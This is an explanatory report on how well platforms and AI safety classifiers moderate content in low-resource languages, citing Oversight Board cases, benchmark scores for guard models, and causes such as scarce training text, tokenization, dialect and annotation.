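# Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages When AI Generation Is Cheap

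## What does it take to moderate content in a language, and what makes a language low-resource?

Content moderation means screening what people post on online platforms and deciding what breaks the platform's rules. Large platforms use software to score posts and pay reviewers to read some of them. Fact-checkers, and on some platforms ordinary users, add corrections to misleading posts. All of this requires knowledge of the post's language, and platforms have far more of it for English than for Tamil, Quechua or Tigrinya. A low-resource language has little digital text, few test datasets or few institutions working on it, however many people speak it. Generative AI now produces fluent text, audio and images in many such languages at little cost, so it matters more who or what can check content in them.

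### The path of a post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published outlines of its moderation process that are a reasonable guide to how a large platform works. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a safety classifier, a machine learning model that predicts whether a new post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. The classifier can recognise hate speech in a language only if it has learned from examples in that language, or if what it learned in another language carries over (cross-lingual transfer). Meta adds that its models learn from reviewers' decisions, so the models presumably get fewer corrections in languages with few reviewers.

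Software can match posts that are near-copies of material Meta has already ruled on, with little analysis of their meaning. But small edits can change whether a post is misleading. In Meta's example, two small changes of wording make a misleading health headline accurate. A program that compares the two images may miss the difference, which a person who reads the language would see at once.

For everything else, the platform has to choose the scores at which it acts. TSPA, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes a system that removes a post automatically if it scores above 0.99 and queues it for a person if it scores between 0.8 and 0.99. Below that, the post stays up unless somebody reports it. Raising a threshold spares more legitimate posts but misses more hate speech. Engineers can safely reuse a threshold they chose using English posts only if a score of 0.99 means the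 same thing in Amharic, and checking that requires a set of Amharic posts that competent Amharic speakers have already labelled.

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, posts in the queue go to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise. Software orders the queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a classifier that performs poorly in a language also ranks posts in that language poorly. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers covering more than 80 languages, but a reviewer who covers a language may still be poorly matched to a post in it. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua and found that moderators often had to judge posts in dialects other than their own, which led to many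 errors.

A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal. *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes one case from start to finish. In January 2022 an Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had promised to reopen schools for girls. A user clicked "report post" but did not complete the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which scored the post as a possible violation and sent it to an Urdu-speaking reviewer, who removed it the same day for praising a terrorist organisation. Meta also restricted the account of the page's administrator. The newspaper appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal. The post then entered a queue meant to catch wrongful removals. It stayed there because fewer than 50 Urdu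 reviewers worked on that queue in mid-2022 and the software had given the post too low a priority. Meta restored it about five weeks after the removal, once the Board had taken up the case.

Both reviewers could read Urdu, so language did not cause the original mistake. Meta's rules allowed news reporting on the Taliban, but its internal guidance defined praise so broadly that the Oversight Board could see why the reviewers went wrong. The shortage of Urdu readers caused harm later, when someone should have caught the mistake. The Board also found that five months after Meta changed the relevant rule in US English, it had still not updated the Urdu version.

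Alongside this pipeline, fact-checkers assess whether a post is true or authentic, rather than whether it breaks a rule against hate or violence. The usual result is a label or a link to more information. Fact-checkers have to understand the claim and know the local sources that could settle it. Community notes use volunteers for similar work. Users write and rate notes that add context, and a note appears on a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This requires enough active raters who read the language and differ in their views.

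The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes a case where these people were missing. Less than two weeks before the region's elections of October 2024, a party-affiliated outlet with about 4 million followers posted a two-minute recording, probably fake, in which two politicians from the rival party seemed to plan to rig the vote. Two users reported the post, but Meta closed both reports without review, then used a classifier score to reject an appeal. Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available for the election. It labeled other posts with the same clip, but the label did not exist in Sorani Kurdish, even though Facebook's menus do. The reported post drew about 200,000 views and never received a label.

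Meta is changing how it divides moderation between software and people. According to its March 2026 update, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. It is hard to say how well the newer systems judge content in the added languages, because Meta gives its early results by type of violation, such as scams and impersonation, and not by language.

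### Three kinds of scarcity

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 research papers on language technology, found limited agreement on what makes a language low-resource. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at about 40%. Other criteria included small numbers of speakers, a shortage of linguists, missing software, poverty, and exclusion from schools and government.

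*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) offers a division that suits moderation better. Mustafa and Wu drew it up for a review of 37 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems.

Data scarcity is a shortage of text from which a model can learn the language. It makes classifiers worse.

Evaluation scarcity is a shortage of tests designed for the language. It does not necessarily make a classifier less accurate, but it prevents the platform and everyone else from knowing how often the classifier is wrong.

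Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research groups, trained annotators and community organisations that could supply the text or the tests. Research is heavily concentrated on English. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), Nicholas and Bhatia counted the languages named in the abstracts of 5,290 papers from the main professional association for language technology. English appeared in 311 and German, the next most common, in 27. Another 4,720 named no language, which almost always means the paper is about English.

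Bengali is the standard example of a widely spoken language that researchers still class as low-resource. Mustafa and Wu put it at about 230 million native speakers. Its presence online is small for a language of that size, although estimates differ widely. W3Techs, which surveys the languages of websites, finds that about 0.1% of them use Bengali. OBDILCI, which estimates shares of web pages, puts Bengali at 1.48% and English at about 20%. Even the higher figure for Bengali is only around half of its speakers' share of the world's population. Bengali Wikipedia had about 191,000 articles in September 2026, while French Wikipedia had about 2.8 million, even though French has far fewer native speakers.

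Bengali is short of text data but has more safety tests than that shortage would suggest. Researchers have built at least two safety benchmarks for it, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench, and Mustafa and Wu observe that good coverage tends to go with dedicated institutional investment. They also find that safety tests barely cover the languages of Central Asia, most of sub-Saharan Africa, or the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Bengali is therefore in a different position from Quechua or Tigrinya, although all three are called low-resource.

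Among very small languages, the one with fewer speakers can also have better digital support. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* compares Cherokee, an endangered language with around 2,000 speakers, with Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000. Cherokee has the better digital support.

### Precision, recall and rare harm

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful post that it fails to flag, so the post stays up. A false positive is an acceptable post that it flags, which either takes down legitimate speech or wastes a reviewer's time. The Kurdish recording is an example of the first and the Urdu news report is an example of the second, though people were also involved in the Urdu case.

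Two measures correspond to these errors. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier that flags everything gets a low F1 score because its precision is very low, even though its recall is perfect.

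Precision also depends on something outside the classifier, namely prevalence, the share of all posts that are harmful. If *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of acceptable posts that the classifier wrongly flags), then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, acceptable posts so outnumber harmful ones that even a small *f* produces more false alarms than there are harmful posts.

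In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) judged an average of 0.29% of tweets hateful across eight major languages. The following illustration uses that prevalence with invented error rates. Of 1,000,000 posts, 2,900 are hateful and 997,100 are not.

| Illustration | Stronger classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
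| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hateful posts caught | 2,610 | 2,030 |
| Hateful posts missed | 290 | 870 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 9,971 | 29,913 |
| Precision | about 21% | about 6% |
| F1 score | about 34 | about 12 |

About one in five posts flagged by the stronger classifier is hateful, compared with about one in sixteen for the weaker. If the platform removed every flagged post without review, the weaker classifier would take down three times as many legitimate posts and still leave up three times as much hate. The two are close in accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, at 99.0% for the stronger and 96.9% for the weaker. But accuracy is the crudest measure, and a program that never flagged anything would beat both at 99.7%.

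The gap is also easy to miss in testing. Many test sets contain a far higher share of hateful posts than real traffic does, because researchers need enough examples to measure performance. If half the posts in a test set were hateful, the same two classifiers would have precision of about 99% and 96%. A platform that relied on those figures might well conclude that the weaker classifier was good enough to use.

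### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the share of content needing review that a reliable classifier or a competent person can judge in time to matter. A label that arrives after a vote does little for the voters, and the Urdu newspaper's report on schools was five weeks old when Meta restored it.

Capacity can fall behind because the classifier is less accurate or because there are more posts. Continuing the illustration, suppose that a platform's reviewers in some language can read 5,000 flagged posts a day, take them in no particular order, and always judge correctly. With the stronger classifier, they would find about 1,040 of the day's 2,900 hateful posts, or 36%. With the weaker one, they would find about 320, or 11%. If the number of posts doubled and the same share were hateful, reviewers using the stronger classifier would still find about 1,040, but out of 5,800. Capacity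 would fall to 18% even though the posts were no harder to judge.

Platforms can do better than this by triage, using classifier scores to decide what reviewers see first, but the workload is still heavy. *HateDay* (2024), which used a dataset representing one day on Twitter, estimated that reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20 to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries it covered. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. For Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate* (2024) found that reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hate and reviewing 10% would catch 76%. In a language with a million posts a day, reviewing 10% means that people who know the language must read 100,000 posts daily.

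## How much accuracy do safety classifiers lose outside the major languages?

In published tests, safety classifiers lose from about one point of F1 to more than 40 outside the major languages. The loss is smallest where developers trained the classifier on the language, and largest in African languages in which it had no safety training. The tests cover guard models, which screen chatbot prompts and responses, and hate speech classifiers, which screen social media posts. Outside researchers can run many of both, but generally not the classifiers inside Facebook or YouTube. Most of the figures below therefore describe tools that a platform could use, and only suggest how its own tools perform.

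### Guard models

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of guard models in African languages. It builds on questions written for a Google project by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers. The questions were meant to make chatbots fail. One concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

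For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other language models then wrote a pair of short conversations between a user and a chatbot, one in which the chatbot follows the policy and one in which it breaks at least one rule. The guard model has to tell which is which. The researchers translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate and kept 2,307 test items in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

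They ran eight guard models and seven general-purpose language models under three conditions. In the first, the policy and the conversation were both in English. In the second, the conversation was in an African language but the policy stayed in English, roughly as when an American company applies its English rules to users in Kano. In the third, both were in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for four of the guard models and for DeepSeek-3.1, a large general-purpose model.

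| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Policy translated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, are nearly perfect in English but lose 12 to 14 points when the conversation is in an African language. When the policy is in that language too, the smaller version loses another 7 points and the larger one another 30, so a larger model evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest of the 15 models when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language, but still finished 18 points below its English score.

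The score of PolyGuard, trained for safety moderation in 17 languages, does not fall at all, but it is already low. Each question produced one conversation that follows the policy and one that breaks it, so a program that flagged everything would have perfect recall, about 50% precision and an F1 score of about 67. PolyGuard scores below that in all three conditions, and it misses a larger share of violations in English than in the African languages. Part of the explanation is that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard learned fixed categories of harm in training, so a test with different rules for every question puts them at a disadvantage even before translation.

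The averages also hide large differences between the ten languages. With everything translated, the models misjudged 24% of items in Swahili and 32% in Zulu, compared with 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Random guessing would misjudge about 50%. However, the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 test items, and the Luganda figure on 74.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the conversations are synthetic and Google Translate probably introduced some of the errors. The researchers scored the translations automatically and set a minimum score after one native speaker in each of four languages checked 20 items. They then applied the same minimum to languages in which nobody had checked any items. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, which scored close to zero. Policies scored lower than conversations. In Igbo, the conversations averaged 92 out of 100 and the policies 43, and three-quarters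 of the Igbo items fell below the minimum.

Some garbled rules may well have survived, so the second condition, which keeps the policy in English, seems the more reliable measure. Eleven of the 15 models scored above 80 in English, and ten of those lost between 11 and 19 points when the conversation changed language. The eleventh, a small Qwen model, lost 29.

Human translation removes much of this doubt, and the gap it reveals in Southeast Asia is smaller. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), fluent speakers corrected machine translations of English test items into Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and native speakers wrote new prompts about local topics. The study reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100, but a point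 on this scale is not equivalent to a point of F1.

The models scored 5 to 6 points lower on average than they did in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. On translated prompts, Qwen3Guard fell from 94.1 in English to 90.6, one of the larger versions of PolyGuard from 92.2 to 85.2, and OpenAI's moderation service from 88.0 to 78.3. PolyGuard's English score on this test was high enough for a loss of accuracy in other languages to show.

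The subject of a prompt affected scores more than its language did. Some prompts asked for content that breaks local taboos, such as an article encouraging people to do something their country considers offensive. Scores on these were about 36 points lower than on general topics, and the drop was as large in English as in the local languages. The scoring method may explain part of the drop. The researchers counted disputed prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones, and this measure tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. Even so, a test that only translates American examples into Thai will miss much of what makes moderation in Thailand difficult.

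A single score also doesn't show which kind of error is increasing. *SingGuard* (2026) reports precision and recall separately for Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, on two multilingual prompt sets. Precision was about 95% on both, but recall was 58% on one and 29% on the other. Nearly all of the model's errors were harmful prompts it missed. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) also describe guard models that block a request in a major language but miss the same request in a smaller one.

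### Hate speech in posts that people wrote

Mustafa and Wu found that multilingual safety tests rely heavily on translated English prompts. For hate speech, researchers have collected more text from people who use the languages every day.

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) is the broadest African collection, with tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi and Zulu. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neither. The researchers scored each classifier by averaging its F1 scores for the three labels. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 with 20 labelled examples in the prompt. Without examples, the best open language models averaged about 37. A much smaller model did best, with 78.2. Its developers had pre-trained it on African languages, and the researchers then trained it on all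 the AfriHate tweets together.

*AfriHate* has no English comparison, so its scores can't measure how much performance drops from English, but they do show how much it varies among African languages. GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 46 in Tigrinya and 75 in Yoruba. Some of that difference comes from the labels, because a classifier cannot consistently match annotators who disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached only 0.46 in Tigrinya, against 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu.

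A model's score for hate alone can be much worse than its average. In Yoruba, the small model trained only on Yoruba tweets scored 84 for abuse and 81 for harmless tweets but 7 for hate. The Yoruba dataset contains 150 hateful tweets out of nearly 4,900. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, scored 53 for hate. The specialised Yoruba model would therefore be almost useless to a platform that bans hate but tolerates ordinary insults, even though models of this kind have the best average across the collection.

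*AfriHate* searched for tweets with hateful keywords, so these scores, like those on many test sets, are higher than a platform should expect in practice. *NaijaHate* measured the difference on Nigerian Twitter using average precision, which is precision averaged over different levels of recall. The best classifiers scored between 83% and 90% on samples rich in hate. On a random sample of about 30,000 tweets, the best score was 34%, and no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%.

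Off-the-shelf tools did far worse on the random sample. GPT-3.5 reached an average precision of 3% and Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, reached 4%, although both had managed about 60% on a sample rich in hate. The model trained on Nigerian tweets reached 34% on the same random sample, roughly eight times as high. That gap is better evidence of unequal service than the trained model's fall from 90% to 34%, because any classifier loses precision when hate is rare.

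*NaijaHate*'s random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain. Because 77% of Nigerian tweets are in English and about 1% each are in Hausa and Yoruba, the paper mostly measures how well classifiers work on Nigerian English and provides little evidence about Hausa or Yoruba.

Language models that reason at length before answering have done better on languages spoken in Southeast Asia. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote short test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and combined them with an earlier set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore. Each sentence checks one skill, such as recognising a threat or noticing that a speaker is rejecting a hateful statement. OpenAI's o3 scored between 80 and 89 in all eight languages, with no clear penalty for the smaller ones. Its lowest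 scores were in Thai and Tagalog, but it did better in Tamil (86) than in Mandarin or Singlish (both 83).

Cheaper models do show a gap between languages. Pangea, an open multilingual model, scored 74 in Vietnamese and 54 in Tagalog, a language missing from its multilingual training. SeaLLM, built for Southeast Asia, also scored 74 in Vietnamese but only 55 in Tamil. These gaps matter because a platform screening a billion posts may not want to pay to run o3 on each one.

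The sentences in *SEAHateCheck* are easier to classify than real posts in some respects. Most come from translated templates, and the team kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. About two-thirds are hateful. The tests also leave out deliberate language mixing, which is common online in the region.

Perspective API, a familiar moderation tool, supports 18 other languages but not Urdu, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), which instead tested five general-purpose language models on Urdu hate speech. A general-purpose model will at least return an answer for text in an unsupported language, but someone has to test whether its answers are reliable in each language.

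### Legitimate speech wrongly flagged

Most of these results concern harm that a classifier misses, or a score that combines missed harm with false alarms. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured the two errors separately, using sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked in eleven languages. Some sentences are harmless but look like hate, for example because they quote an insult to condemn it, deny a hateful claim, or swear at nobody in particular. Others are hateful but contain no slur or swear word. The table shows how two guard models did in three of the languages. The Hindi sentences are in Latin script, as is much informal Hindi online.

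| Language | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 26% | 1% | 9% |
| Arabic | 69% | 29% | 16% | 63% |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 57% | 20% | 40% | 77% |

In every language, both models flag many harmless texts that resemble hate speech. PolyGuard does so most often in Arabic, but this could be chance. Its highest and lowest rates are about 12 points apart, which is about the gap that chance alone would produce with eleven languages and test sets of this kind if its true rate were the same in every language. The differences between languages in missed hate speech are much too large for chance to explain.

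The Hindi row shows why the two error rates should be read together. Both models flag the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi but also miss the most hate there. A company that published only its wrongful flags would appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The same study also tested a simple list of offensive words, which flagged 4% of the harmless Arabic sentences and 53% of the English ones, but missed every hateful Arabic sentence in this test.

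This evidence suggests that the extra errors outside English are mainly missed harm, while wrongful flags are common in every language tested. The conclusion is tentative because none of the eleven languages is as short of data as Ewe or Twi. The test sentences also follow templates, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. All three authors have ties to a company that develops the kind of moderation system they recommend, although they used public data and tested only openly available systems, none of them the company's.

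Other studies show which kinds of posts are wrongly flagged. Ng and colleagues found that models did worst on counter-speech, where someone repeats a hateful statement to oppose it, and also performed poorly on hateful statements that the speaker negates. People arguing against hate are the most likely to write such sentences. In *NaijaHate*, a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you?", because one word in it is spelled like an American slur against Jews. The same classifier did not give these tweets very high scores when it was trained on Nigerian tweets.

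The best-known case of both errors on a live platform is Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. In a 2022 review commissioned by Meta, the consultancy BSR concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic, relative to the number of users, and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought that the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, and that posts had often gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

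Hebrew did not suffer more removals than Arabic, though it has only a fraction of the speakers. The case looks similar to the result for the word list. A tool that works poorly in a language wrongly flags content, and harmful content stays up when there is no tool.

Meta responded by building a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and looking into ways to route Arabic posts by dialect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Meta was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because the classifier had too little data to work properly. The newspaper also reported that, after the Hamas attack that month, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to hide hostile comments from the usual 80% to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. The lower threshold would hide more legitimate comments along with the hostile ones. In January 2025 Meta said it would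 require much higher confidence before its systems took posts down.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Safety classifiers probably lose little accuracy in the smaller languages that developers choose to train on. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for English and ten Indian languages. In its developers' own evaluation, the F1 score for users' prompts was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 in the other ten languages. For chatbot responses, the scores were 89.4 and 88.4. A gap of about one point is small enough to ignore for most purposes, if it stays that small on text from other sources.

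But even a recent model can do much worse in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) describes a guard model that beat the strongest earlier one by 5 points on a largely translated test in 17 languages. Its scores in European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic were all within 4.4 points of its English score, but it scored only 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. It missed 22% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 5% in English, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and was included in the training data.

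A better model can even widen the gap. Sabadin and colleagues compared the smallest version of Qwen3Guard with one more than ten times its size. They measured how often each ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless look-alike, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across nine of the eleven languages, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Latin-script Hindi on the same sentences, so the sentences were readable.

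A trend is harder to see for African languages, because Abdullahi and colleagues tested their models at one point in time and Muhammad and colleagues used a different task. The strongest general-purpose models in any of these tests date from 2025. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on representative samples of tweets, but in major languages. The best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable and may lose less accuracy in Hausa or Burmese than earlier models did. Or they could repeat Qwen3Guard's pattern of large gains in most languages and almost none in those already furthest behind.

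## Why do classifiers make more mistakes in these languages?

A classifier that misses hate speech in Hausa may have learned from too little Hausa, split the words badly, or learned a definition of hate that doesn't fit northern Nigeria. These problems usually occur together, and few experiments separate them. Many of the best examples come from *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 people working on language tools or harmful-content detection, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

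### Training text

Before a model learns to recognise hate speech, it learns the language itself through pre-training on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. FineWeb2, a widely used open collection, contains over 4 billion documents in languages other than English. About 13% are in Russian, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). *Apertus* (2025) reports that Hindi accounts for only 0.45%.

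Much of the text in the smallest languages is religious. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In about 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Quechua researchers told Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Training on these texts gives a model few examples of the insults people use on Facebook. Nicholas and Bhatia add that web text in Tigrinya and Uyghur may consist of a few Wikipedia articles or parliamentary records, or of bad machine translation from English.

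Azime and colleagues compared the amount of FineWeb2 text in 14 African languages with GPT-4o's performance in each. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, while Wolof was among the weakest. The sample is small, though, and languages with more text probably have other advantages too.

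### Tokenization

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually built from the character sequences that occur most often in the training text. Common English words stay whole. Quechua, however, has long words built from parts that each carry meaning. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer with little Quechua in its training text may split words in the middle of these parts, leaving the model with meaningless pieces.

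Amharic poses a harder problem because its words are built around a root of consonants. The root s-b-r gives *säbbärä*, "he broke", and *säbari*, "breaker". Each Amharic character combines a consonant with a vowel, so no sequence of characters spells the root in both words. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, built a tokenizer that gives each root its own token. They compared it with a version that split words in the same way but assigned the roots at random. The real roots improved recognition of names in Amharic news by almost 5 F1 points, and a second implementation gave nearly the same result. But the models were very small and trained from scratch. They also cite a study of 70 languages in which the fit between tokens and meaningful word parts explained little of the variation in performance.

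A language's script can matter more than how much text it has. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares 111 languages using the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open Chinese model. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English for the same sentences. Odia and Burmese did worse than Māori, even though Qwen3 officially supports them and not Māori. Balanced training data doesn't remove the problem. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of five languages still produced meaningless fragments 89% of the time in Arabic, compared with 58% in English.

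Misspellings make the problem worse. According to *TokSuite* (2025), errors such as typos and missing spaces lowered performance by an average of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in other languages. In Turkish, a misplaced space in *gün sayısı* ("day count") broke the phrase into meaningless pieces. Such errors are common in social media posts, and people trying to get past a filter make them on purpose.

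None of these studies measured how much tokenization affects hate speech detection. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy on exam-style questions in 16 African languages varied with the number of tokens per word, but notes that this number also reflects how much training data a language has. Tokenization probably contributes to classifiers' mistakes, but less than the shortage of text does.

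Older moderation systems also make mistakes because they reduce words to a root before classifying them. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that software shortens *mulaicchu*, a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout". The classifier then ignores the word.

### Language identification, dialect and mixed languages

A platform often needs to know what language a post is in before it can choose a classifier or a reviewer. Azime and colleagues report that, on a standard set of test sentences, GPT-4o identified the language correctly about 98% of the time for western, northern and southern European languages but only 80% of the time for African ones. Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, was correct 63% of the time for African languages.

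Languages are harder to identify in social media posts than in test sentences. Tamil researchers said that identification tools confuse Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text, because Tamil, Kannada and Telugu share many words. Scraping tools often labelled posts in Latin script as English. Misidentifying the language affects every later step. One company tried to send posts to people with the right expertise, but this often failed because language identification was poor, and Kenyan moderators ended up labelling Swahili dialects they did not understand.

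Even a correct label such as "Arabic" can cover dialects that differ greatly. Nicholas and Bhatia describe a classifier whose training data included only a few examples of one Arabic dialect. It misread words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which led to the removal of many posts by and for LGBTQ Arabic speakers.

The clearest measurement of how much dialect lowers accuracy comes from English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, tested 20 guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects, even though the models had been trained on enormous amounts of English. Further training on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, but the models still missed about 6 percentage points more harmful content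 in six of the dialects.

Code-switching, or mixing languages, also makes text harder to classify. Protesters in Kenya used the hashtag #TupataneTuesday ("let's meet on Tuesday"), which is in Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English. To split it correctly, software has to recognise that the first word is Swahili and the second is English. Tools built for one language handle mixed text badly. A Tamil researcher said that software trained on pure Tamil to label nouns and verbs works poorly on the mix of Tamil and English that people write online.

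### Slurs, harm categories and labels

During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa*, "spots", to stir up hatred and violence. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. Both words look harmless when translated literally, so translating a post before classifying it would not help. The people Shahid and colleagues interviewed gave examples of this kind but no error rates. The best available measurement is Tasawong and colleagues' Southeast Asian test. Models scored lower on its prompts about local taboos even in English, so they lacked local knowledge as well as language skills.

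Developers also have to decide what counts as harm, and definitions drawn up in one country can fail in another. A Swahili researcher said that Google's Perspective API applied an American scale to Kenyan speech. Americans may call a friend "dawg", but in Kenya the word is disrespectful. Americans treat "fat" as an insult, but the researcher said that many Africans associate it with beauty and wealth. A classifier that applies the American meanings therefore misses the insult in "dawg" and wrongly flags "fat". Similarly, a Kenyan team labelled tweets claiming ethnic superiority as hate speech, but Twitter left them up.

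The choice of annotators also matters. One Indian team's annotators included survivors of harassment, who recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of harassing women. A researcher on the team thought that the gig workers that companies usually hire, most of them men, would have called such comments harmless.

Small languages often have too few annotators. A researcher in Peru said that the team relies on volunteers to label Quechua posts and can't rush them, so labeling even part of the data takes months. Annotators can also disagree often, as they did on the Tigrinya tweets collected by Muhammad and colleagues. If two labels were equally common, the Tigrinya agreement score of 0.46 would mean that two annotators chose the same label for only 73% of posts. A classifier trained on such labels learns from contradictory examples.

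More annotators won't help much if the category is unclear. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting toxic posts politely, reports that a single label in its Hebrew test data covered explicit insults, political disapproval and partisan hate speech.

### How a model trained mainly on English handles other languages

Classifiers work at all in languages with few labelled examples because of cross-lingual transfer. A multilingual model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever the language. In Nicholas and Bhatia's Turkish example, a model can connect *yağmur* (rain) and *şemsiye* (umbrella) even if the two never appear together in its training data, provided it has linked each word to its English equivalent. In the same way, a classifier that has learned to recognise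 English threats may recognise a Turkish threat, because the model represents the two similarly.

Transfer between languages works only if the model has enough text to represent the smaller language's words correctly. It usually works better between related languages because shared vocabulary, script and grammar make it easier. One researcher used this to explain why IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, performed poorly in Tamil. Hindi and Marathi belong to the same family, so text in one can help the model with the other, but Tamil belongs to a different family.

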